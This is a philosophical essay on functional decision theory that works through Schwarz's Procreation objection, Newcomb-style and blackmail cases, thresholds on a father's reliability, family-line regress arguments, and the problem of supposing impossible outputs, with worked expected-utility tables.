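# Procreation Cases and Hitchhiker Cases as Objections to Functional Decision Theory

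## What functional decision theory says and how it differs from its rivals

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it regards her decision as the output of a procedure, and picks the output that would have the best results if the procedure gave it everywhere it runs. The same procedure can run in her own head, in the mind of someone who predicts her, and in the mind of someone who reasoned the same way before she was born. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

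Academic philosophers have been slow to take up the theory. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his views in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. His objections include a case called Procreation, in which an FDT agent has children and is miserable because her father probably reasoned as she does. Defenders point to cases that seem to favour the theory, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects the traveller to pay her afterwards. Both kinds of case depend on exactly what an FDT agent computes.

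### Expected utility and the meaning of "if"

Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility. The agent lists the outcomes that each option might have, gives every outcome a number (its utility) for how much she wants it, and weights the numbers by probability:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o, if a) × U(o)

Here a is an option, P(o, if a) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theories disagree about how to interpret this supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a woman who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An onlooker who learns that she took the $1 may infer that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $100 and the onlooker asks what would have happened had she taken the $1 instead, the answer is that she would have been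 poorer.

EDT uses the "if" of learning. The agent takes the act that would be the best news:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

"Argmax over a" picks the option a that makes the expression after it largest. P is the agent's probability distribution over ways the world might be, E is the expectation under P, V is the utility of the outcome, and the vertical bar means "given that". Obs = x means that she has observed x, and Act = a means that she does a.

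CDT uses the "if" of intervening:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

G is a graph that shows which variables cause which, and "do" is an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the operation as deleting the equation that normally determines the agent's act, replacing it with a fixed value, and recomputing everything causally downstream of the act while leaving everything upstream unchanged.

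The standard smoking lesion problem separates the two rules. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than nonsmokers. EDT conditions on the act, which means comparing people who in fact smoke with people who don't, and so it picks up the correlation. CDT intervenes on the act, which means comparing a world in which everybody smokes with one in which nobody does, and the lesion is equally common in both. On the usual analysis, an EDT agent who enjoys smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while a CDT agent smokes because abstaining would not change whether she has it.

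### One function, several runs

FDT keeps the idea of intervening but changes what the agent intervenes on. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the change with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both add 6288 and 1048, and both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but it would be foolish to suppose that one working calculator gave a different sum while the other still showed 7336. They call this relation between physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*.

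"Cheating Death in Damascus" distinguishes subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green. The paper treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

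On this view, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent is in the position of the second calculator. Predictor and agent both work through the agent's procedure, so they reach the same answer unless one of them makes a mistake. They can do this at different times. In the companion paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) observe that the prediction could predate the agent's birth, which matters a good deal in procreation cases, where the earlier reasoner is a parent.

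The formula puts the procedure where CDT had the act:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P, V, E, a and "do" mean what they meant before. The graph G now records logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice. On the left, it is the agent's answer. Inside the "do", it is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the procedure's output given these beliefs, this graph and this observation. She can reason about this variable without knowing its value. She sets it to each option in turn, recomputes everything that depends on it, including her own act and any forecast made by running the procedure, and compares the results.

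The position of the observation x also differs between the formulas. In those for EDT and CDT, x comes after the conditioning bar, as something the agent takes as given. In the formula for FDT, x appears only in the name of the variable, where it specifies that the agent is choosing the output her procedure returns on seeing x.

The formula requires a graph that nobody yet knows how to construct in general. If a procedure returns "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, and supposing that it returned "defect" is like supposing that 6288 plus 1048 equals something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to reason about such suppositions in a principled way. They take the graph as given and say that inferring its dependencies from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Soares and Levinstein add that there is no full theory of when two different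 algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. This hardly matters in the textbook cases, because the dependence is part of the case's description.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known of those cases is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent may take box B alone or take both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time puts the million in B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take B alone.

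An EDT agent takes only box B. Doing so is strong evidence that B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that B is empty, so its expected value is (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000.

A CDT agent starts with some probability f that B is already full and holds it fixed because her act cannot alter the contents. Her expected payoff is f × $1,000,000 if she takes only B and f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she takes both boxes, so she takes both whatever f is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds B empty and gets $1,000.

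An FDT agent calculates the expected payoff of each possible output of her decision procedure. Setting the output to "one box" changes both her act and the forecast, so B is 99% likely to be full and the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives $11,000. She therefore takes one box, without relying on a belief in backward causation.

The FDT agent's sums match the EDT agent's, but the reasons differ, as the smoking lesion shows. The lesion does not evaluate anyone's decision procedure, so the FDT agent's graph has no path from her procedure to the cancer, and she smokes, as the CDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion case is badly confused because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and they prefer a blackmail case. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter if and only if either her house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on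 reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying proves that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents don't pay, because paying does not get rid of termites.

The disagreement over the boxes does not depend on near-perfect prediction. If the predictor's reliability is p, an FDT agent compares p × $1,000,000 with (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and takes one box whenever p is above 0.5005. But she does need the forecast to come from running her procedure. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that taking both boxes is plainly right in feasible set-ups where the predictor merely exploits statistical patterns among people. Such a predictor looks more like the lesion than like the second calculator, so an FDT agent might well agree with him. Neal also argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's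 thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the simulation, and then even a CDT agent has a causal reason to take one box.

### When both boxes are transparent

Yudkowsky and Soares take a harder version of Newcomb's problem from the writer Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor filled B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The agent sees the million in B.

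EDT and CDT agents both take the two boxes here. They treat it as given that B is full, and on that assumption two boxes are worth $1,001,000 and B alone is worth $1,000,000. A competent predictor foresees this choice, so these agents rarely see a full box.

The FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She is choosing what her decision procedure outputs when she sees a full box, and the predictor consulted that same output to decide whether to fill it, so what she sees depends on her choice. Suppose she would take both boxes if she found B empty. Her options then compare as follows.

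| | Output on seeing B full: one box | Output on seeing B full: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right (99%) | B is full, she gets $1,000,000 | B is empty, she gets $1,000 |
| Predictor wrong (1%) | B is empty, she gets $1,000 | B is full, she gets $1,001,000 |
| Expected value | $990,010 | $11,000 |

If she is unsure what she would do on finding B empty, and gives probability q to taking both, the totals become $990,000 + $10q and $10,010 + $990q. One box still wins for every q. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint two of the totals in these examples, $990,000 for the EDT agent and $10,010 here, but neither slip affects a verdict.)

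The disputes over procreation and hitchhiker cases arise from two features of this calculation. First, an FDT agent considers what her decision procedure outputs everywhere it runs, including in another person's mind at an earlier time. Second, she still counts outcomes that her observations have ruled out. For example, even when she can see a million dollars in the box, she evaluates taking both boxes by giving most of the weight to a situation in which that box is empty.

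Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept the extreme consequences of this view. In another of their examples, a blackmailer has a program that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. He runs it only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 in expectation and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. She refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000.

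Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each situation she might observe, and judges it by its expected utility before taking her present observation into account. This updateless approach comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of that theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares use single acts in their paper for simplicity, and expect the difference between choosing acts and choosing policies to matter only in problems with several agents.

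Yudkowsky and Soares argue for leaving the $1,000 mainly from results: agents who would leave it nearly always find the million, while agents who would take it nearly always find an empty box. They add that CDT and EDT agents, given advance notice, would bind themselves to take one box, and ask why an agent should need to bind herself if she can simply act that way. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and still irrational to leave the $1,000 once the boxes are in view. Causal decision theorists often object that the predictor merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what people do.

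A different defence tries to make the second feature less strange. The blogger Heighn, in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, argues that when a predictor works by simulation, the agent cannot know that she is the real chooser, so what she seems to see does not settle what is in the box. This helps when there is a simulation, but a predictor might instead study a brain and deduce what its owner will do without creating anyone who has the experience of choosing. The FDT agent's calculation would then give the same result, even though she would know that the box in front of her was full.

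## Schwarz's Procreation case and how the theory reaches its verdict

Procreation resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A father takes the place of the predictor, and the agent's own existence, which she can plainly see, takes the place of the full box. Schwarz introduces the case while answering the argument that FDT agents fare better than others. He grants that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should consider how its dispositions will affect the situations it meets. But he thinks an FDT agent goes further and bases her choice on benefits that her own dispositions could not have produced.

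### The case

Schwarz tells the story in the first person. With a daughter as the agent, his stipulations are these:

- She is wondering whether to have children, and knows for sure that doing so would make her life miserable.
- She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice.
- She also has reason to believe that he followed FDT.
- If FDT were to recommend not having children, there is a significant probability that she would not exist.
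- She highly values existing, even miserably.

Schwarz does not say that the daughter prefers a happy life without children to a miserable life with them, but she evidently does, since otherwise she would have no dilemma. He also does not specify which decision theory she follows, so he can compare a daughter who follows FDT with one who follows CDT, when both have fathers who followed FDT.

If FDT recommended against having children, her father would probably have had none and she would not exist. She would rather exist miserably than not at all, so it would be better if FDT recommended having children. FDT therefore recommends having them.

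Schwarz adds that this slightly confirms her belief about her father, because she knows that he did decide to have a child. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that he followed FDT, and thinks that an FDT father would certainly have had a child while any other father would have had a 50% chance of doing so. Her existence should then raise her confidence to two thirds. But she never becomes certain, which matters to Schwarz. When a commenter objected in 2022 that the father could not have faced the same choice, Schwarz replied that he had written only that she has reason to believe her father did.

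### Two claims about the case

Schwarz claims that the daughter should not have children and that FDT therefore gives her the wrong advice. He also claims that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

Schwarz supports the first claim by appealing to intuition, which he knows has limits. He writes that in a similar disagreement about blackmail, neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises. The second claim compares how two people's lives go, so we can check it with numbers.

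For Schwarz and the blogger omnizoid, the second claim is not enough to establish the first. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid defends CDT's verdict by pointing out that people who follow CDT's advice do better, while those who follow Heighn's are miserable. But neither omnizoid nor Schwarz thinks that rational people always do better. Schwarz begins his post with three situations in which, on the standard view, it would be better to be irrational, and omnizoid imagines a demon who tortures only the very rational. The second claim is more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they believe in FDT because it succeeds in getting utility.

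### Why Schwarz finds it stranger than blackmail

In a blackmail case, an FDT agent refuses to pay because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz thinks this is bad advice once the threat has arrived, but he can see what the agent gains from being disposed to refuse. The blackmailer has studied her and treats her differently because of that disposition.

The daughter gains nothing comparable from her disposition. Her father made his choice before she existed, and he was not trying to predict hers. If an engineer had designed her to remain childless, her father would still have had her. The benefit appears only if we suppose that FDT itself had given a different answer to her father and everyone else who followed it.

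In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls that many of his undergraduates argued for taking one box because committing to it would make it likely that the predictor puts in the million. They agreed that this reasoning applied equally when both boxes were transparent. Like Joyce and Burgess, Schwarz accepts binding oneself before the prediction but denies that anyone could rationally decide to take one box afterwards. The daughter cannot bind herself beforehand, because her father has already chosen by the time she exists. The argument that FDT agents merely do what they would have bound themselves to do is therefore hard to apply to her, unless one imagines her making commitments before she existed.

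Schwarz also asks why FDT needs such a sweeping supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice in the problem she faces. This is at least possible, whereas a mathematical function could not have had a different output. In Newcomb's problem this supposition would still favour taking one box, because the predictor would have noticed what kind of person she was. In Procreation, which FDT treats like Newcomb's problem, it would presumably favour remaining childless, since her father would have had a child whatever kind of person she turned out to be.

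Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily adopt the narrower supposition, because they rely on the broad one elsewhere. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can affect the other's choice, but they know that they reason in the same way. An FDT agent asks how this very course of reasoning should conclude, and cooperates. The twin only has to run the same procedure and doesn't have to predict her. Yudkowsky and Soares even imagine two species that arrive at the same decision theory independently, without needing any causal link between them. A father who followed FDT in exactly the same choice fits this description well, so Schwarz is applying their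 definition of subjunctive dependence as they state it. This leaves open whether a father's choice really could be the same as his daughter's.

### The FDT agent's calculation

Schwarz gives no numbers, but in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn supposes that a life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the daughter and a life with children is worth $100,000, with dollars standing for utility. Never existing has a value of zero in the calculations. Heighn also supposes that her father acted in line with FDT's recommendation with probability 0.99. This probability, p, is the father's reliability, and it has to account for every way his choice might have differed from hers. He might have followed another theory, faced a different choice, or made a mistake.

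An FDT daughter calculates the expected utility of each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "have children", her father probably had a child, so she probably exists, and she has children herself and is miserable. If it outputs "refrain", her father probably had no child, but there is a 1% chance that he had one anyway, in which case she exists, remains childless and is happy.

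| | Output: have children | Output: refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Father acts in line with FDT (99%) | She exists and is miserable: $100,000 | She does not exist: $0 |
| Father does the opposite (1%) | She does not exist: $0 | She exists and is happy: $1,000,000 |
| Expected value | $99,000 | $10,000 |

She has children because $99,000 is more than $10,000.

She does not exist in two of the four outcomes. Although she knows that she exists, she includes those outcomes in the sum, just as an FDT agent facing a full box still counts outcomes in which it is empty.

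As a result, most of the column for refraining does not involve her refraining. She doesn't exist in 99% of that column, and the entire $10,000 comes from the other 1%. In his referee's report, Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if an FDT agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, although in some cases she evaluates the act by looking only at situations in which she doesn't perform it. He recommended that they instead say plainly that she supposes FDT to have a certain output. That wording makes the table at least coherent, but it also makes it clearer that the daughter is choosing what would have been best for FDT to recommend, which need not be what is best for her to do now.

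### Why CDT and EDT agents refrain

A daughter who follows CDT holds fixed whatever she cannot causally affect, including her father's past decision to have a child. Having children gives her $100,000 and refraining gives her $1,000,000, so she refrains, whatever the value of p.

An EDT daughter might side with the FDT daughter if she could somehow decide without knowing whether she existed, just as EDT and FDT agents both take one box when the box is opaque. Her choice might then be strong evidence about her father's. Having children would be good news, because it would suggest that he had done the same, and she could arrive at the same $99,000 and $10,000.

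But she knows that she exists, and the EDT formula has her take this as given before she evaluates either act. The probability that her father had a child is therefore already 1:

P(father had a child | she exists, she has children) = P(father had a child | she exists, she refrains) = 1

Her choice cannot be evidence for or against something she is certain of. It might still be evidence about how her father thought. If she refrains, for instance, she may become less confident that he followed the same theory as she does. But her utility depends only on whether she exists and whether she has children, so this makes no difference to her. Like the CDT daughter, she compares $1,000,000 with $100,000 and refrains.

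These verdicts bear out Schwarz's second claim. If both exist, an FDT daughter gets $100,000 and a CDT daughter gets $1,000,000. Heighn agrees that the FDT agent has the worse life, but mistakenly puts the difference at $990,000. Heighn's figures of $1,000,000 and $99,000 actually differ by $901,000. Even that difference is misleading, because the $99,000 takes into account the chance of never existing and the $1,000,000 does not.

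To compare the daughters on equal terms, we can calculate their prospects before either exists. Both fathers follow FDT, which on these figures recommends having a child, so each daughter has a 99% chance of existing. The FDT daughter's prospects are worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and the CDT daughter's are worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The CDT daughter does ten times as well by this measure too. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in Procreation. The calculation supports him as long as every father follows FDT regardless of which theory his daughter follows, which is the stipulation Heighn thinks is unfair.

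### How reliable the father has to be

Schwarz says only that there is a "significant probability" that the daughter would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. He does not put this probability, p, at 0.99. Whether an FDT agent has children depends on how large p is.

Let H be the value of the happy life and M the value of the miserable one, with H greater than M, M greater than zero, and nonexistence worth zero. The output "have children" is worth p × M, and the output "refrain" is worth (1 − p) × H. An FDT agent has children only if

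p × M > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + M) > H, and so

p > H / (H + M)

With Heighn's utilities this is 1,000,000 / 1,100,000, or about 0.91. If p were 0.75, having children would be worth $75,000 and refraining $250,000, so the FDT daughter would refrain. Yet a 75% chance of never having existed is surely significant, so Schwarz's conclusion does not follow from his stipulations as he words them.

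This derivation assumes that the father is equally reliable whichever way FDT's recommendation goes, but a father who didn't follow FDT might have been likely to have children anyway. A similar limit applies without this assumption. The output "have children" is worth at most M, even if it guarantees that the daughter exists. The output "refrain" is worth H multiplied by the probability that her father would have had her regardless. If that probability is M/H or more, refraining is at least as good. With Heighn's utilities M/H is 0.1, so FDT favors having children only if the daughter is more than 90% sure that she would not have existed if FDT had recommended refraining.

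The threshold depends heavily on the utilities. If the happy life stays at $1,000,000, the threshold varies with the value of the miserable life as follows.

| Value of the miserable life | An FDT agent has children only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| $900,000 | 0.53 |
| $500,000 | 0.67 |
| $100,000 | 0.91 |
| $10,000 | 0.9901 |

Because H is greater than M, the threshold is always above one half. It rises as the miserable life gets worse, so the more dreadful FDT's advice would be, the more reliable the father must be for an FDT agent to follow it. In the last row, even Heighn's 0.99 is slightly too low, since having children is worth $9,900 and refraining is worth $10,000.

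Schwarz can easily restore his verdict by stipulating a higher p. He could also keep p modest and use his last stipulation, that the daughter highly values existing. The verdict depends on how much better each life is than nonexistence, and valuing nonexistence at zero and the miserable life at $100,000 makes that difference rather small for someone so keen to exist. If nonexistence is instead worth −$9,000,000 to her, the happy life is $10,000,000 better than not existing and the miserable life is $9,100,000 better, so the threshold is 10,000,000 / 19,100,000, or about 0.52. Having children still makes her life worth $900,000 less. An FDT daughter with these preferences would accept the misery even if her father were only slightly more likely than not to have acted as FDT recommends.

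Thresholds like this are an ordinary feature of FDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's $1,000 blackmail example, an FDT agent refuses while the chance of a mistaken threat is below 0.1%, and pays when it is higher. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 in expectation. They presumably mean 0.11%, at which it would cost $1,100.) A commenter pointed out that FDT agents do pay sufficiently fallible blackmailers. Schwarz agreed, but replied that they would still refuse some possible blackmailers who are reliable but not perfect, and would be much worse off for refusing. He could make the same reply about fathers in Procreation. He needs only one version of the case in which FDT gives bad advice, and Heighn's version, with a father who is 99% reliable, is enough.

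Below the threshold, neither of his claims holds. An FDT daughter remains childless and is as happy as a CDT daughter. Her existence also becomes evidence that her father did not follow FDT in the same choice, instead of evidence that he did, because FDT recommends refraining and he had a child.

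## Whether parent and child face the same choice

The FDT daughter has children because she thinks her father made the same choice by the same procedure. But if the choice was the same, having a child made him miserable too. Two commenters on Schwarz's post asked why an FDT father would have had a child, and both concluded that the case is impossible.

### A father with no reason to have children

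The comment from January 2019 considers a deterministic version of the case, in which the father has a child if and only if his daughter does. She has children because otherwise she would not exist. Her father had her for the same reason, as his own father had him, and so on back through the family. But the first ancestor doesn't owe his existence to anyone who reasoned this way. Having children would only make him miserable, so he has none, and his supposed descendants never exist. The commenter concluded that no FDT agent can face Procreation, and that no designer needs to worry about how one would fare in it.

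The October 2022 comment goes back only one generation. The daughter's existence depends on what FDT recommends, but her father's does not, so FDT would have recommended that he remain childless. If he had a child anyway, something about his decision must have been different, and the commenter thought any such difference would break the connection between his decision and hers.

Schwarz replied to the 2019 comment that he meant all his cases to be non-deterministic, so a CDT agent could do better than an FDT agent in them. He repeated to the 2022 commenter that the daughter only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and added that CDT and EDT can analyse the situation without paradox. He was willing to be corrected about what FDT implies, but only by someone who applied the theory to the case.

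These replies show that the story is consistent, since fathers make mistakes and daughters can be wrong about their fathers. But they don't explain why an FDT father would have a child on purpose. If a careful daughter concludes that he would have chosen not to, she should infer from her own existence that he made a mistake or didn't follow FDT. She then has little reason to treat his choice as depending on the same output as hers. Stipulating that she fails to notice this would not help much, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only when the agent's beliefs are accurate, so they could dismiss a case that works only if the daughter is deluded.

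But the 2022 commenter concludes too quickly, because the father's existence depended on the grandfather's choice, just as the daughter's depends on the father's. If the grandfather also followed FDT and faced this choice, father and daughter are in the same position. The difficulty is with the first person in the family line, and it depends on what that person knew.

### A family line

Neither Schwarz nor the commenters work through an example. One simple example is a family line in which each person has at most one child. The founder would have existed whatever FDT recommended, perhaps because his parents did not choose whether to have him. Everyone in the line follows FDT without error and cares only about their own life. As before, a happy life without children is worth H = $1,000,000, a miserable life with a child is worth M = $100,000, and never existing is worth $0.

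Suppose first that the founder knows he is the founder. He exists whatever FDT tells someone in his position to do, so he compares $1,000,000 with $100,000 and refrains, and the line never starts. Later members, if there were any, would also refrain because they would know their places. The founder's child would decide knowing that she is second, while her father decided knowing that he was first. No one would have the same input as their parent, so no one would have a reason to treat the parent's choice as tied to their own, and the commenters are right about families like this.

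Now suppose that nobody can tell where they are in the line. The founder and all his descendants have the same evidence, so FDT must give them all the same answer. Let r be each person's credence that he is first.

| | Output: have children | Output: refrain |
|---|---|---|
| She is the founder (r) | She is miserable: M | She is happy: H |
| She comes later (1 − r) | She exists and is miserable: M | She does not exist: $0 |
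| Expected value | M | r × H |

Having children is the better choice only if M is greater than r × H, which with these figures means r must be below 0.1. The same limit applied earlier to the chance that the father would have had his daughter regardless, and it applies here for the same reason, since a founder exists regardless of what FDT recommends. If the line has room for twenty generations and she thinks each place in it is equally likely to be hers, r is 0.05, so having children is worth $100,000 and refraining is worth $50,000. With ten generations the two are equal, so having children is better only if the line has room for at least eleven.

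(Here r is her credence before she works out what FDT recommends. If FDT recommended refraining, only founders would exist, and anyone who knew this would be certain of being first. An FDT agent still uses the original figure, as she does when the boxes are transparent.)

When r is low enough, the founder has a child even though it makes him $900,000 worse off, because he can't rule out that he owes his own existence to an ancestor who did the same. This lets the line get started. The regress argument therefore rules out Procreation for FDT agents only when the family consists of perfect FDT followers and its founder knows he is the founder.

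To meet the ignorance requirement, a founder only has to be unsure whether his parents once faced this choice and reasoned as he does, and most people know little about how their parents came to have them. Someone who knows that FDT dates from 2017 may doubt that ten generations of ancestors used it, but people can follow a procedure that has no name. The line can also be much shorter if its members care more about existing. If never existing is worth −$9,000,000, as in the earlier variation, r only has to be below 0.91. A parent and a child are then enough, provided neither can tell which one they are.

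Schwarz's point about non-determinism helps even when the founder knows that he is the founder. Suppose such founders have a child by mistake 1% of the time, and their descendants know only that they are not founders. Let s be a descendant's credence that she comes immediately after the founder. No descendant can exist without the founder's mistake, so having children is worth 0.01 × M and refraining is worth 0.01 × s × H. The 0.01 cancels, and having children is worth more whenever s is below 0.1. A single accident, however unlikely, can therefore start a line that later generations continue deliberately. But a daughter who knows that she was the accident should still refrain.

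### The same function and the same input

The family line assumes that people with the same evidence face the same choice. FDT's formula requires more than this, because any change in the agent's beliefs, graph or observations gives a different variable FDT(P, G, x). A difference in preferences does too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, people with the lesion like smoking and people without it don't, so each group has its own variable, and setting one to "smoke" doesn't change the other. On a strict reading, a father who minded children less than his daughter does, or who remembered different things, was computing something different, so supposing a different output for her would not mean supposing a different output for him.

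No real father and daughter meet this standard, because they have different memories and each wants their own existence. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't insist on the standard, because the twins in their prisoner's dilemma each want the money for themselves and are still supposed to be running the same procedure.

They relax the standard further in an example about exercise. A woman would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, but she would gain $1,000 from each visit she skips. A CDT agent always skips, because going today won't make her go next week. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be similar. If there are "no relevant differences" between the decisions, she should assume that going today means she will keep going, so she goes. Her observations will have changed by next week, so the example works only if she may ignore changes that have no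 bearing on the decision.

By this looser standard, a father can face the same choice as his daughter. His memories and birth year don't matter, but his beliefs about his own parents do. If he was sure that his existence didn't depend on FDT's answer, he had no reason to have a child, and his decision was relevantly different from hers. If he suspected the same thing about his father that she suspects about him, his position was much like that of the woman deciding about the gym a week later. The 2022 commenter is right that a difference between father and daughter could break the connection between their decisions, but they need not differ in a way that matters.

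A looser standard can also connect decisions that an agent would do better to treat separately. In November 2022 another commenter under Schwarz's post described an aeroplane with three identical autopilots, which issue commands many times a second and control the plane by majority vote. A CDT autopilot can't work out how to steer, because the other two will outvote it whatever it does. An FDT autopilot supposes that all three give the same command, so it can choose how to steer. But it was in nearly the same situation a moment ago. If it considers a different command now and supposes that it gave a different command then too, it has to imagine a flight that conflicts with its instruments, and the commenter feared that the plane would crash. Schwarz at first saw no reason why it should. He later agreed that FDT is likely to go wrong when the right act depends on the exact details of the actual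 past and present, though he wanted a simple example to confirm the hunch.

The strict standard removes this danger. The instruments show slightly different readings each time, so the earlier commands were outputs for different inputs and can be held fixed. But it would also separate the woman's decision today from her decision next week, and the father's decision from his daughter's. Defenders of FDT have so far given only examples, but they need a rule for which differences are relevant if they are to keep the connections they want and avoid the others.

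The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two agents run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. The two run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different algorithms if it means the same. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation settles which is the case, and that this is also true of an agent and her predictor.

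This particular example seems to me*less* troubling for FDT than it first looks, because the two displays vary together on either interpretation.

If 2 plus 2 equaled 5, one machine would show 5 and the other −5. Father and daughter are also unlikely to disagree about notation. But MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to mirror FDT's algorithm, and an agent who supposed a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy.

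### Supposing a false output

Even if father and daughter share a procedure and an input, she still has to work out what would be true if the procedure returned "refrain". If it in fact returns "have children", she is supposing a mathematical falsehood. In his referee's report, Schwarz wrote that he knew of no good models for supposing impossible propositions, and he gave several reasons to worry about this.

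Mathematicians do sometimes appear to suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction. Reasoning this way, the daughter could conclude that she would not exist if FDT recommended refraining, but she could equally conclude that she would exist and be happy. The 2019 commenter ran into this problem in the deterministic case. From the guarantee that father and daughter choose alike and the fact that she exists, the commenter could prove both that she should have children and that she shouldn't.

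Her probabilities would also become incoherent. While she supposes that FDT recommends refraining, she is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms entail that FDT does not recommend refraining, and the rules of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT inherits a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference. But Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

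It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may hold fixed its answers to others, a question Schwarz raises. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. In the family whose members know their places, the founder's daughter has no reason to have children if his answer stays fixed when she supposes a different answer for herself, but she may have them after all if his answer changes with hers.

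MacAskill doubts that the supposition has the consequences Yudkowsky and Soares want. When he imagines a world in which 6288 plus 1048 is not 7336, its laws of nature are radically different, and it contains no atoms or anything of value. Until someone explains how to make such suppositions properly, he regards FDT as a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this difficulty and call it "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a forecast of her act would change if her procedure had a different output. People already answer such questions when they notice that someone is predicting them.

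The comparison with mathematicians helps only for the start of the daughter's deliberation, when she doesn't know FDT's answer, just as nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true. Once she has worked out FDT's answer, she still has to say that refraining would have been worse, and to say this she must suppose something she knows to be false.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off, since its followers imagine an agent's body taking one box while her decision procedure still selects two. Schwarz rejects this description. He holds that a causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if she took one box imagines deciding to take one box, which is possible.

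Researchers sympathetic to this kind of theory recognised the problem before Schwarz raised it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) considered an updateless agent who evaluates each policy by conditioning on the claim that her algorithm selects it. For every policy the algorithm does not select, that claim has probability zero, so the usual rule for conditioning gives no answer. They asked which laws of logic such a false claim would violate and how the violation would affect other claims, but were not sure that these questions made sense. Methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims have since improved. They ease the worry about coherence by letting a reasoner be certain of some axioms while unsure what follows from them, but they don't determine what would be the case if a claim known to be false were true.

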